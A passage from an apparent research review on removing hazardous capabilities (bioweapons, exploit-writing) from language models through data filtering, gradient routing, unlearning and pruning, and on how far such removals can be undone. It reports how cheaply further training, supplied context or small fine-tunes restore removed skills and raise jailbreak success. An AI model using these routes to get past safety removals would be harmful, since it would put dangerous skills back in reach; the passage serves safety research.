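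*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) filtered hazardous biology from the training data of much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first kept every document containing fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which was more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the hazardous subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

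They compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter drops every document that the word list flags, without using the classifier. This removes about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the higher-quality text used in the final phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it drops about 5%.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests outside biology. On hazardous biology, they scored at chance when they couldn't choose an answer by comparing listed options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same material, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but the drop was smaller than the one from Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training. Some of the remaining score may come from test-taking skill, which also inflated scores after unlearning.

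### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless article may contain two hazardous sentences, but a document filter has to keep or drop all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the closest retain domain. They chose medicine because models small enough to train repeatedly know too little about weapons. A small language model identified the medical tokens from context, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. During training, they either skipped those tokens when adjusting the weights or replaced them with a placeholder.

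In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. Some of the collateral loss from document filtering therefore comes from removing useful text along with the medical text.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the slowdown grew with size. In the largest models it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. Under the usual rule for matching a model's size to its training data, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an ordinary model with roughly 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in their main experiments, so the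 exact slowdown seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the data.

The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the ordinary model in biology and about the same in other subjects. After being trained to hold conversations, the models with token filtering still wrote grammatical answers to health questions, but the answers were rarely correct. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Filtering had left these models with general language ability but little medical knowledge.

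*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment and measured a model's error in predicting the correct answers to exam questions. At about a billion parameters, document filtering raised this error by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Biology was meant to be kept, but its error rose about a third as much as medicine's. The filter had removed the fifth of the text that looked most medical, which probably included a lot of biology, so the rise in biology may not come from an ability the two subjects share.

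### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filters depend on accurate labels, which are hard to get. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Such labelling errors harm localisation less than filtering, even though localisation keeps the hazardous text in the training data.

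The basic technique, gradient routing, comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024). Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a few weights in every layer before training starts and treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as the forget domain passes through the whole model, but training sets the gradients of all the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
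- For text that is clearly harmless, training switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Uncertain or unlabelled text trains the whole model in the normal way.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The unlabelled text will include some hazardous documents that the classifier missed. A filter would let the model learn everything in them. With localisation, the reserved weights already specialise in the subject, so a missed document mostly changes those weights, an effect researchers call absorption. Deleting those weights later removes much of what the model learned from the document. Shilov and colleagues saw absorption when they trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights.

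They also measured how much Spanish got past the reserved weights. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But English and Spanish share few words, which makes them unusually easy to separate.

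Biology in English Wikipedia was a harder case. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models and compared localisation with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Localisation left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects fell between that of the two filtered models. On general subjects, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power.

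The narrower filter dropped no medicine or chemistry articles, yet the model trained on what remained was worse at predicting text in the neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything. Some of a model's ability to predict medical text evidently comes from training on biology.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each subject its own small module, so a developer can train one model and switch subjects on for approved users. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in models with 800 million parameters. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as training a separate model on filtered data.

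The measure here is the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting a kind of text. A lower ratio means more complete removal. When half the training data had no labels, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the forget domains and the modules left 0.60. Even perfect labels don't bring the ratio to zero. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them. Most of what helps predict those stories, including grammar and how plots work, also appears in other stories.

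### Protein models that never saw a virus

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, directly measured how much skill carries over from retained material to removed material. Protein models read proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn by predicting hidden letters. Unlike ordinary language models, they can't answer questions or follow instructions. They have a great advantage over text models in this experiment, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. A filter can use those records, so it doesn't have to guess what each item is about, as it would with text.

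The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. For most sizes they made five versions, one with all the data and four with increasingly broad filters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. A broader one removed all viral proteins (0.9%), and the broadest also removed similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%).

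They tested whether the models could predict hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effects, and identify distant parts of a protein that touch when it folds. For mutations, the score is the correlation between a model's ranking and laboratory measurements, averaged over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral ones. The table shows how the filter for all viral proteins changed performance on them:

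| Parameters | Rise in error when predicting amino acids | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On non-viral proteins, the error in predicting amino acids changed by at most 0.008 at any model size. The pattern was similar for identifying which parts of a protein touch. The largest model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 points on non-viral ones.

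The results for mutations also show how much of the benefit of scale survives filtering. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one:

0.071 / 0.196 = 36%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. For non-viral mutations, the filtered models got 99% of the usual gain, with an interval of 96% to 103%.

Withholding less than 1% of the data separated the two skills, even though they rise together with size in the unfiltered models and a factor analysis of those models would assign them to one general factor. The skills do share some ability, since general knowledge of proteins carried over to viruses, but this probably supplied less than half of the improvement that scale normally brings.

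Most of the effect comes from one family of viruses, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. Among families with enough test sequences, it accounted for about 78% of the largest model's extra error in predicting amino acids. The correlation for mutations fell by 0.342 on its six sets of measurements, which account for just over half of the total drop across all 31. Retroviridae is the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any drop. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by 0.018.

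General knowledge might be enough to predict influenza proteins, or the unfiltered model may have learned little about them that a filter could remove. Some evidence supports the second explanation: unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins much better than those of any other viral family, and filtering tended to reduce performance more on families they had predicted well. The 36% averages very different cases, so we shouldn't expect the same figure for another group of proteins, let alone for exploit-writing.

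Some of the remaining skill came from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, rather than from general knowledge. When the researchers removed those proteins too, the largest model's error on viral proteins rose by a further 0.086, about 1.5 times the original increase. A skill that survives a filter may therefore depend on a few training examples that closely resemble the removed material.

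How much carried over also depended on the task. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well a mutated virus functions) more than predictions of whether a protein stays stable. This makes sense if stability follows similar physical rules in all proteins while fitness depends more on the particular virus. Practice at ranking non-viral mutations also helped the largest filtered model rank viral ones, raising its correlation from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model with the same practice still scored 0.091 higher.

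The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could explain some of the differences between sizes. They also stopped training earlier than the designers of the original models had. The gap on viral proteins was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have widened it.

### What it costs to bring the subject back

In O'Brien and colleagues' study, models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of further training on text related to hazardous biology. Methods applied after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking, one of these methods, but did not give the filtered models hazardous knowledge. This is strong evidence that Circuit Breaking hides knowledge, while filtering prevents the model from learning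 it.

Other studies found smaller differences. The table shows how much further training restored the removed subject, as a multiple of what it took after unlearning with RMU:

| Study | Subject | Document filtering | Token filtering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 6.5 to 7 | | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.5 | 3 to 13 | |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.7 | 1.5 | |

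The first row is close to a fair test of unlearning, because the filtered models had the same design as the unlearned model and had seen little of the subject. The unlearned model needed a seventh as much training as the strictly filtered one to catch up with an ordinary model, so it must have kept traces of what it had learned.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered, so the last row is not clear evidence that filtering failed. In absolute terms, their filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, which is too little to learn much medicine from. The model had trained on web pages, and the test measured how well it predicted medical papers, so it may mostly have learned their style. The filter may also have left plenty of medicine in the training data.

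Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of normal training, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the medical skill took 20 times as much training as after filtering alone. The two models predicted general text almost equally well, though the one trained with suppression did somewhat worse on general exam questions. General ability may make relearning easier, but it evidently doesn't alone determine how long relearning takes.

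Even the durable results would cost little to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest restoration runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. Suitable text could cost more, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. For protein models, most of the relevant data is already public. Restoring the skill in the largest one cost less than $80 and used under half a percent of the computing power needed to train it.

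It isn't clear whether the missing skill will be harder to restore in larger models. For protein models, the computing power needed rose at least thirtyfold as models grew twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training, and Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew.

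### Would the gap keep growing?

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens with scale. Roland and colleagues tested the widest range of language models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. Larger models have already learned most of that, so more of their improvement comes from facts that appear only in documents about the subject.

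This is hard to reconcile with a general factor that carries every skill along. A growing gap doesn't mean that filtered models stop improving, however. Suppose an ordinary model's error on the subject falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the computing power used in training, and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, as C⁻ᵇ. Leaving out constants, the filtered model matches an ordinary model trained with C^(b/a), so the slowdown is

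C / C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, a hundred times more computing power makes the slowdown ten times larger. But the filtered model's error also keeps falling as computing power increases. In the protein study, too, filtered models got better at viral mutations as they grew. A developer who worries about a fixed level of danger can't rely on the growing slowdown alone, because a large enough filtered model might still reach that level.

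Frontier models are also far larger than any in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Larger training sets make this more likely, since a filter with the same error rate will miss more documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much filtering larger models need as an unresolved question.

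It is less clear whether filtering works for practical skills. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, which may not be the text that teaches a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific facts are easy to withhold because only a small share of documents contain them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge.

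Exploit-writing has something in common with both, since it uses particular facts about software flaws but also skill at reading code, which a model can learn from ordinary programming text. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity results don't show which matters more. Their forget domain consisted of research papers, and they left general code in the training data. They tested how well the model predicted such papers, but not whether it could find or exploit a flaw. Claude Opus 5 learned to write exploits even though Anthropic says it avoided training the model on cyber tasks, which suggests that general skill can contribute a lot.

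Localisation might work for skills that a model learns through practice. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning in an 8-billion-parameter model, though the targets are unwanted habits rather than skills. Settling the question for exploit-writing would require comparing strong programming models trained with and without security material, which none of these experiments did. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

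## Can a capable model work out what was removed?

A capable model can sometimes work out what a developer removed. It can usually use the missing information if someone supplies it, and it can rediscover some methods by reasoning and testing. Neither requires further training, so the model could regain a skill even if the removal left no trace of it in the weights. But it can't recover a fact that it can't infer from what it still knows or can observe.

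### When someone supplies the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models they had trained without hazardous biology material could use such material when given it. They took 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

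This shows that filtered models can still use text about a subject that was removed from their training data. It doesn't show that they can do anything difficult with that text, because the abstracts contained the answers. When the researchers added Circuit Breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, the filtered models failed even when given the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could both train the model further and supply the text.

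In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that no removal method can solve this problem. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

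M(x) ≈ M′(context + x)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal and x is a question about the removed subject. A model that never saw the subject is in the same position, so the researchers conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

The argument is sound for concepts that a user can define in a sentence. However, the paper contains no experiment, and its example, a tiger, is a convenient one. The user must already know the definition, and for a subject like virology, the equivalent might fill many textbooks.

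Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested how far a few examples can make up for a subject missing from the training data. They trained models on English text from before 1931, which contains no computer programs, and then showed them some Python functions. With 100 attempts at each new programming problem, the models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the largest model replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

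Poorly scanned books explain part of the gap, although the largest model did about as well as its modern twin on basic language and number tasks. Performance improved slowly with scale. Even the largest of these models is small, at 13 billion parameters, so a frontier model might learn much more from the same examples.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A removed fact may also follow from facts the model has kept. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily work out the forgotten fact.

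To prevent such deductions, a developer has to remove some of the supporting facts too. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) measured how well existing methods do this. They invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For example, if Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. They trained four models on these facts and then tried to remove one relationship at a time.

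Call a group of facts a blocking set if removing all of them makes the target impossible to deduce, and keeping any one of them would make it possible again. The two measures are

recall = facts removed from the blocking set / all facts in the blocking set

accuracy = facts kept outside the blocking set / all facts outside it

There may be several blocking sets, so the researchers used the one the method had come closest to removing. Some sets contained more than ten facts. None of the four unlearning methods averaged 0.8 or more on both recall and accuracy across 55 targets. The best recall with an accuracy of at least 0.8 was 0.75, so removing even a single fact this way could make the model lose up to a fifth of the others. The damage was greater among family relationships than among biographical facts such as birthplaces.

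These figures measure which facts survived, and the researchers did not test whether the models combined them. But a user could ask a model for each supporting fact in turn and then combine them.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in much larger models, using facts about Harry Potter characters. A model can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. Deleting one of the two parent facts in each route is enough to block both routes. The paper's method gives each fact a weight, which is lower if the model is less sure of the fact, and looks for the set of deletions with the lowest total weight that blocks every route it has found.

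The table shows results for 100 target facts with one unlearning method, gradient ascent. All scores run from 0 to 1. "Routes weakened" measures how much the removal undermined the supporting facts, and "nearby answers" is the share of answers about related facts that stayed the same.

| Model | Facts removed | Routes weakened | Nearby answers | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
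| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest blocking facts | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest blocking facts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A model that gets every question about the supporting facts wrong would also score 1.00, so Gemma's 1.00 isn't a success. Gemma's general knowledge score barely fell, from 0.76 to 0.74, so it had not lost all its knowledge. It may have learned to answer "unknown" to any question about the novels.

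Choosing the deletions carefully avoided that collapse but left more routes open. It also worked less well with more targets. In Qwen, the average score for weakening routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a dangerous subject could involve thousands of facts. When facts are closely connected, even a developer with perfect editing tools has to accept either more collateral loss or more remaining knowledge.

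A model can also infer a fact during training from hints scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction of known cities from places with made-up names, such as City 50337. Each place had about 5,000 statements, none of which named the real city it stood for. When asked which city a place was, the model answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

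The city experiment made inference relatively easy. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, and the model had already learned that Paris exists and where it is, so it only had to recognise Paris under another name. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning. Both models are now old, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability to use facts from earlier training to interpret examples seen later. It is still unknown whether a current model could piece together a filtered subject in this way.

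### Rediscovering a method by trial

Methods are different from facts because a model can test whether a method works. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. They suggest, but did not test, that a model might rebuild the ability to write exploits from basic programming concepts, none of which a developer would want to remove. They consider unlearning most promising for identifiable data, such as one person's private details.

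Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came close to testing it with harmless material. They used unlearning to suppress 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three models. They then gave each model a programming problem that it could solve within the time limit only with the missing algorithm or something equally fast. The model could run code, and after a failed submission it received a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms:

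| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the algorithms. None recovered the other nine, even with 128 attempts each. They recovered the simpler algorithms more often. Gemma recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, in 88% of attempts. It never recovered Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices using unexpectedly few operations, although it succeeded in 88% of attempts when given the steps.

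Feedback raised the model's success rate but not the number of algorithms it recovered. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 20.5% of problems without diagnoses of its failures, 30.1% with its own diagnoses, and 36.6% with a stronger model's. It recovered ten algorithms in all three cases, which suggests that more persistence couldn't make up for the missing idea.

Unlearning may leave traces, so the models may have remembered some of the recovered algorithms rather than rediscovered them. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as rough upper limits. But unlearning also damaged the models' general skills, which probably made rediscovery harder. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition, for example, fell from 82% to 68%. The results show that small models can recover simple methods through reasoning and testing, but not how much a frontier model could recover.

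### What reasoning can and cannot recover

A model can recover removed knowledge only if what it still knows, or a test it can run, rules out the wrong answers. Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers follows from how division works, so anyone who understands division could in principle discover it. A person's date of birth doesn't follow from anything else, so a model without it can only guess, however intelligent it is.

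The models trained on pre-1931 text illustrate the second case. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the largest of these models. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, so the model could not predict later events from its general knowledge of how the world works. The true difference may be larger, because some later text had slipped into the training data.

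Tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down, is also hard to derive. An example is telling by eye that an experiment is going wrong. Even an unfiltered model may have little of this know-how, in which case a developer has little to remove.

The kind of feedback matters as much as the number of missing pieces. Suppose a method requires ten choices with four plausible options each, and the model has no reason to prefer any of them. If it learns only at the end whether everything was right, there are

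4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations, and it needs about half a million attempts on average. If it can check each choice separately, it needs about 2.5 attempts per choice, or 25 in all. General ability helps by ruling out bad options in advance and by finding ways to check each step.

Exploit-writing is one of the easier skills for a model to recover. The model can often read the program that contains the flaw, and a test run can quickly show whether an attempt has worked. If Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5 is right, a model doesn't need direct practice to write exploits, but Opus 5 probably didn't have to rediscover the subject from nothing. The experiment with algorithms suggests that a model would recover simple techniques more easily than ingenious ones.

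Biological facts are harder to work out by reasoning. Many are results of evolution that researchers had to measure, and checking a guess may take weeks in a laboratory. This is consistent with the poor scores of filtered models on hazardous biology. Some biology can still be inferred, as the partial success of the filtered protein models showed. The greater weakness of removing biological facts is that many are published, so a model with a search tool may be able to look them up.

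### Does partial removal still help?

A removal that a determined person can get around may still be worthwhile if it increases the time, money or expertise that person needs. The algorithm experiment gives this some support. A general hint raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate by only nine points, while step-by-step instructions raised it by 42. The model was most useful to someone who already knew how the method worked and so needed the least help. In the biology test, too, the researchers gave the model the right abstract. A novice might not know which paper to look for, although a model with a search tool could help find it.

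Making success rarer gives more protection when each attempt takes longer. Without hints, Gemma recovered Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest set of links connecting all the points in a network, in 3.1% of attempts, or about one in 32. A script can make 32 attempts at a software task overnight, but if each attempt took a week in a laboratory, 32 would take more than seven months. The same partial removal could therefore offer real protection in biology and very little in cybersecurity.

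The missing information may also be hard to supply. If the developer hosts the model, its filters may detect it. Someone who runs a downloaded copy avoids the filters but may still have trouble finding good material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that collecting truly hazardous text could take much more expertise than collecting the milder text they used. They add that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to how much a model learns from it.

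A developer has to weigh these benefits against the protective uses of the same knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Removing that knowledge from a programming assistant could therefore leave the software it writes with more flaws that attackers can exploit.

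## Would a model confined to one domain be free of the problem?

A model confined to one domain would be free of the problem only if the dangerous skill lay outside that domain. A translation model doesn't need to write exploits, but a good programming model may be able to write them because it is good at programming. Capable models are also hard to make narrow. Most specialised models in use are general models with extra training, and they keep nearly all their other skills.

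Confining a model to one domain is attractive because the developer only has to decide what the model should be able to do, whereas filtering and unlearning require someone to think of every dangerous subject in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues describe an alternative to filtering called data curation, in which the developer lists the wanted capabilities and collects training data only for those. A model that had only learned to translate menus would know nothing about pathogens, even if its developer had never considered them.

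A drawback of confining a model to one domain is that the model may need broad training to become good at anything difficult. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that the best models at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. One explanation they consider is that general models have learned many separate circuits, each of which handles one kind of task. A developer should then be able to move the relevant circuits into a specialist model that is just as good. The other is that a single algorithm produces the models' intelligence, which is close to Spearman's view of human intelligence. In that case, it may be hard to build a specialist that matches a general model.

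### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task to test whether broad training can be necessary. Each example is a string of 68 zeros and ones, made up of four switches and 64 digits. Each switch has its own four positions among the digits. When only one switch is on, the network has to say whether the number of ones at that switch's positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 positions together. The network has to learn from examples which positions matter.

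The 16-position task is very hard to learn directly, because partial progress brings no reward. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, since the last digit can always change the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four small tasks can take a shortcut:

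answer for 16 positions = whether p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ is odd or even

Here pᵢ is 1 if the i-th group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The network now has to combine four values instead of 16.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four small tasks and the large one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the large task, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the large task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though a full run contained five times as many examples of the large task as a full run on the mixture.

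Networks with only one hidden layer learned the large task less often (19 of 40) and more slowly. This fits the explanation, because the shortcut takes two steps. But even these networks did better than those trained on the large task alone, so breadth must also have helped in some other way.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. Most real skills also give a learner more feedback, since a half-right program, for example, may pass some of its tests. The order of learning is less strict in real language models. Liu and colleagues found three cases where a model learned a combined task before both of its parts, though in all three, one part was picking out the first letter of a word.

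In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a model from random weights on real text, using only the instructions they wanted it to handle. The model scored nearly 0% because it never learned to produce basic language. This shows that a medical model needs far more text than a set of medical instructions, but it doesn't show that the model needs to know about history or cooking.

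### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If narrow training fails, a developer can train a general model first and then make it smaller. Pruning deletes parts of the network, and the developer usually trains what remains further to repair the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs.

Pruning would give a clean result if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues checked this in small networks that had learned two unrelated families of odd-or-even tasks. To keep one family, they gave every neuron a score:

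score = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

They measured the error on the family they wanted to keep and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. Some neurons mattered for both families. Even after they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted family, a little further training often brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back varied a lot between networks, and in some, pruning removed the unwanted family permanently.

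The results improved when the researchers first trained the network to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer neurons. This training minimises

error on the wanted tasks + λ × Σ √(sum of one neuron's squared weights)

where the sum runs over all the neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the network reduces the penalty most efficiently by setting all of a neuron's weights to zero. The researchers could then prune much further, and they could no longer recover the unwanted family. Skills that are mixed together in a network therefore don't have to stay that way.

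In larger tests, pruning was also the most efficient way to make a small specialist. Michaud and colleagues wanted a network that could recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit-recogniser took fewer neurons and examples than distillation or training from scratch, neither of which could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. They then made specialists in Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Pruning again did best for a given size and amount of training data, though they call this result tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model.

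The choice of which parts of the language model to delete hardly mattered. One pruned model needed 5,365 steps of further training to return to the original error of about 1.3. Another, with parts deleted at random, had an error of 1.301 after the same number of steps. This suggests that knowledge of Python is spread through the whole network, although the further training may also have rebuilt some of what the pruning destroyed. The experiment did not test the Python specialists on other subjects, so it shows that pruning makes models smaller but does not show that it limits their abilities to Python.

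Studies from 2026 disagree about how separate skills are:

- *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that removing the most important 10% or so of neurons destroyed a model's target task, while its performance on other tasks stayed largely stable. These models had been specialised for the target task, which may have made it easier to separate.
- *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studied models that divide their neurons into groups called experts and use only some of them for each token. It found specialisation by subject within and across the experts. Keeping three-quarters of the neurons preserved 90% to 98% of average performance. But the method chose one set of neurons for all subjects together, so it did not test whether one subject could survive alone.
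- *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) pruned models to translate from English into a particular language. The deleted experts were largely the same for each language, and the pruned model could still translate into English. The researchers had isolated translation in general rather than one language.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to get a narrower result by making a model forget everything except one field. They let the model generate text of its own and trained it to make random predictions on that text, while also training it on medical instructions. The table shows percentage scores before and after for two of their models:

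| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 42.9 → 44.7 | 50.6 → 47.5 |
| School arithmetic | 18.5 → 0.0 | 71.3 → 0.4 |
| Easy science questions | 70.5 → 57.4 | 76.3 → 47.9 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 18.1 → 0.1 | 29.2 → 0.3 |

The models kept most of their medical skill and lost arithmetic completely. They kept some science, apparently because questions about biology and health resemble the medical material. The jailbreak results look better than they would for the model alone, because the system gives a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions look random. Further training on just 400 examples raised the rate of successful attacks to about 40%, so most of the harmful skill remained.

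Ordinary medical training made the same models less safe. After Sasaki and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the medical instructions without the forgetting step, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose from 18.1% to 60.3%. A developer who specialises a general model can therefore weaken its refusals without removing any of its dangerous skills.

### How narrow are the specialised models in use?

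Specialised programming models are not narrow. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares Alibaba's programming model with Qwen3-Next, a general model from the same family:

| Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 69.6 | 83.1 |

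The specialist has as much knowledge of other subjects as the general model, and its advantage is larger in mathematics than in programming. In its own field, it came fairly close to Claude Opus 4.5, a leading general model of the time, fixing about 71% of the problems in a set of real software projects, compared with 78% to 79% for Opus. On command-line tasks, however, it scored 36% to Opus's 57%. It uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, so the gap may come from its size rather than its specialisation.

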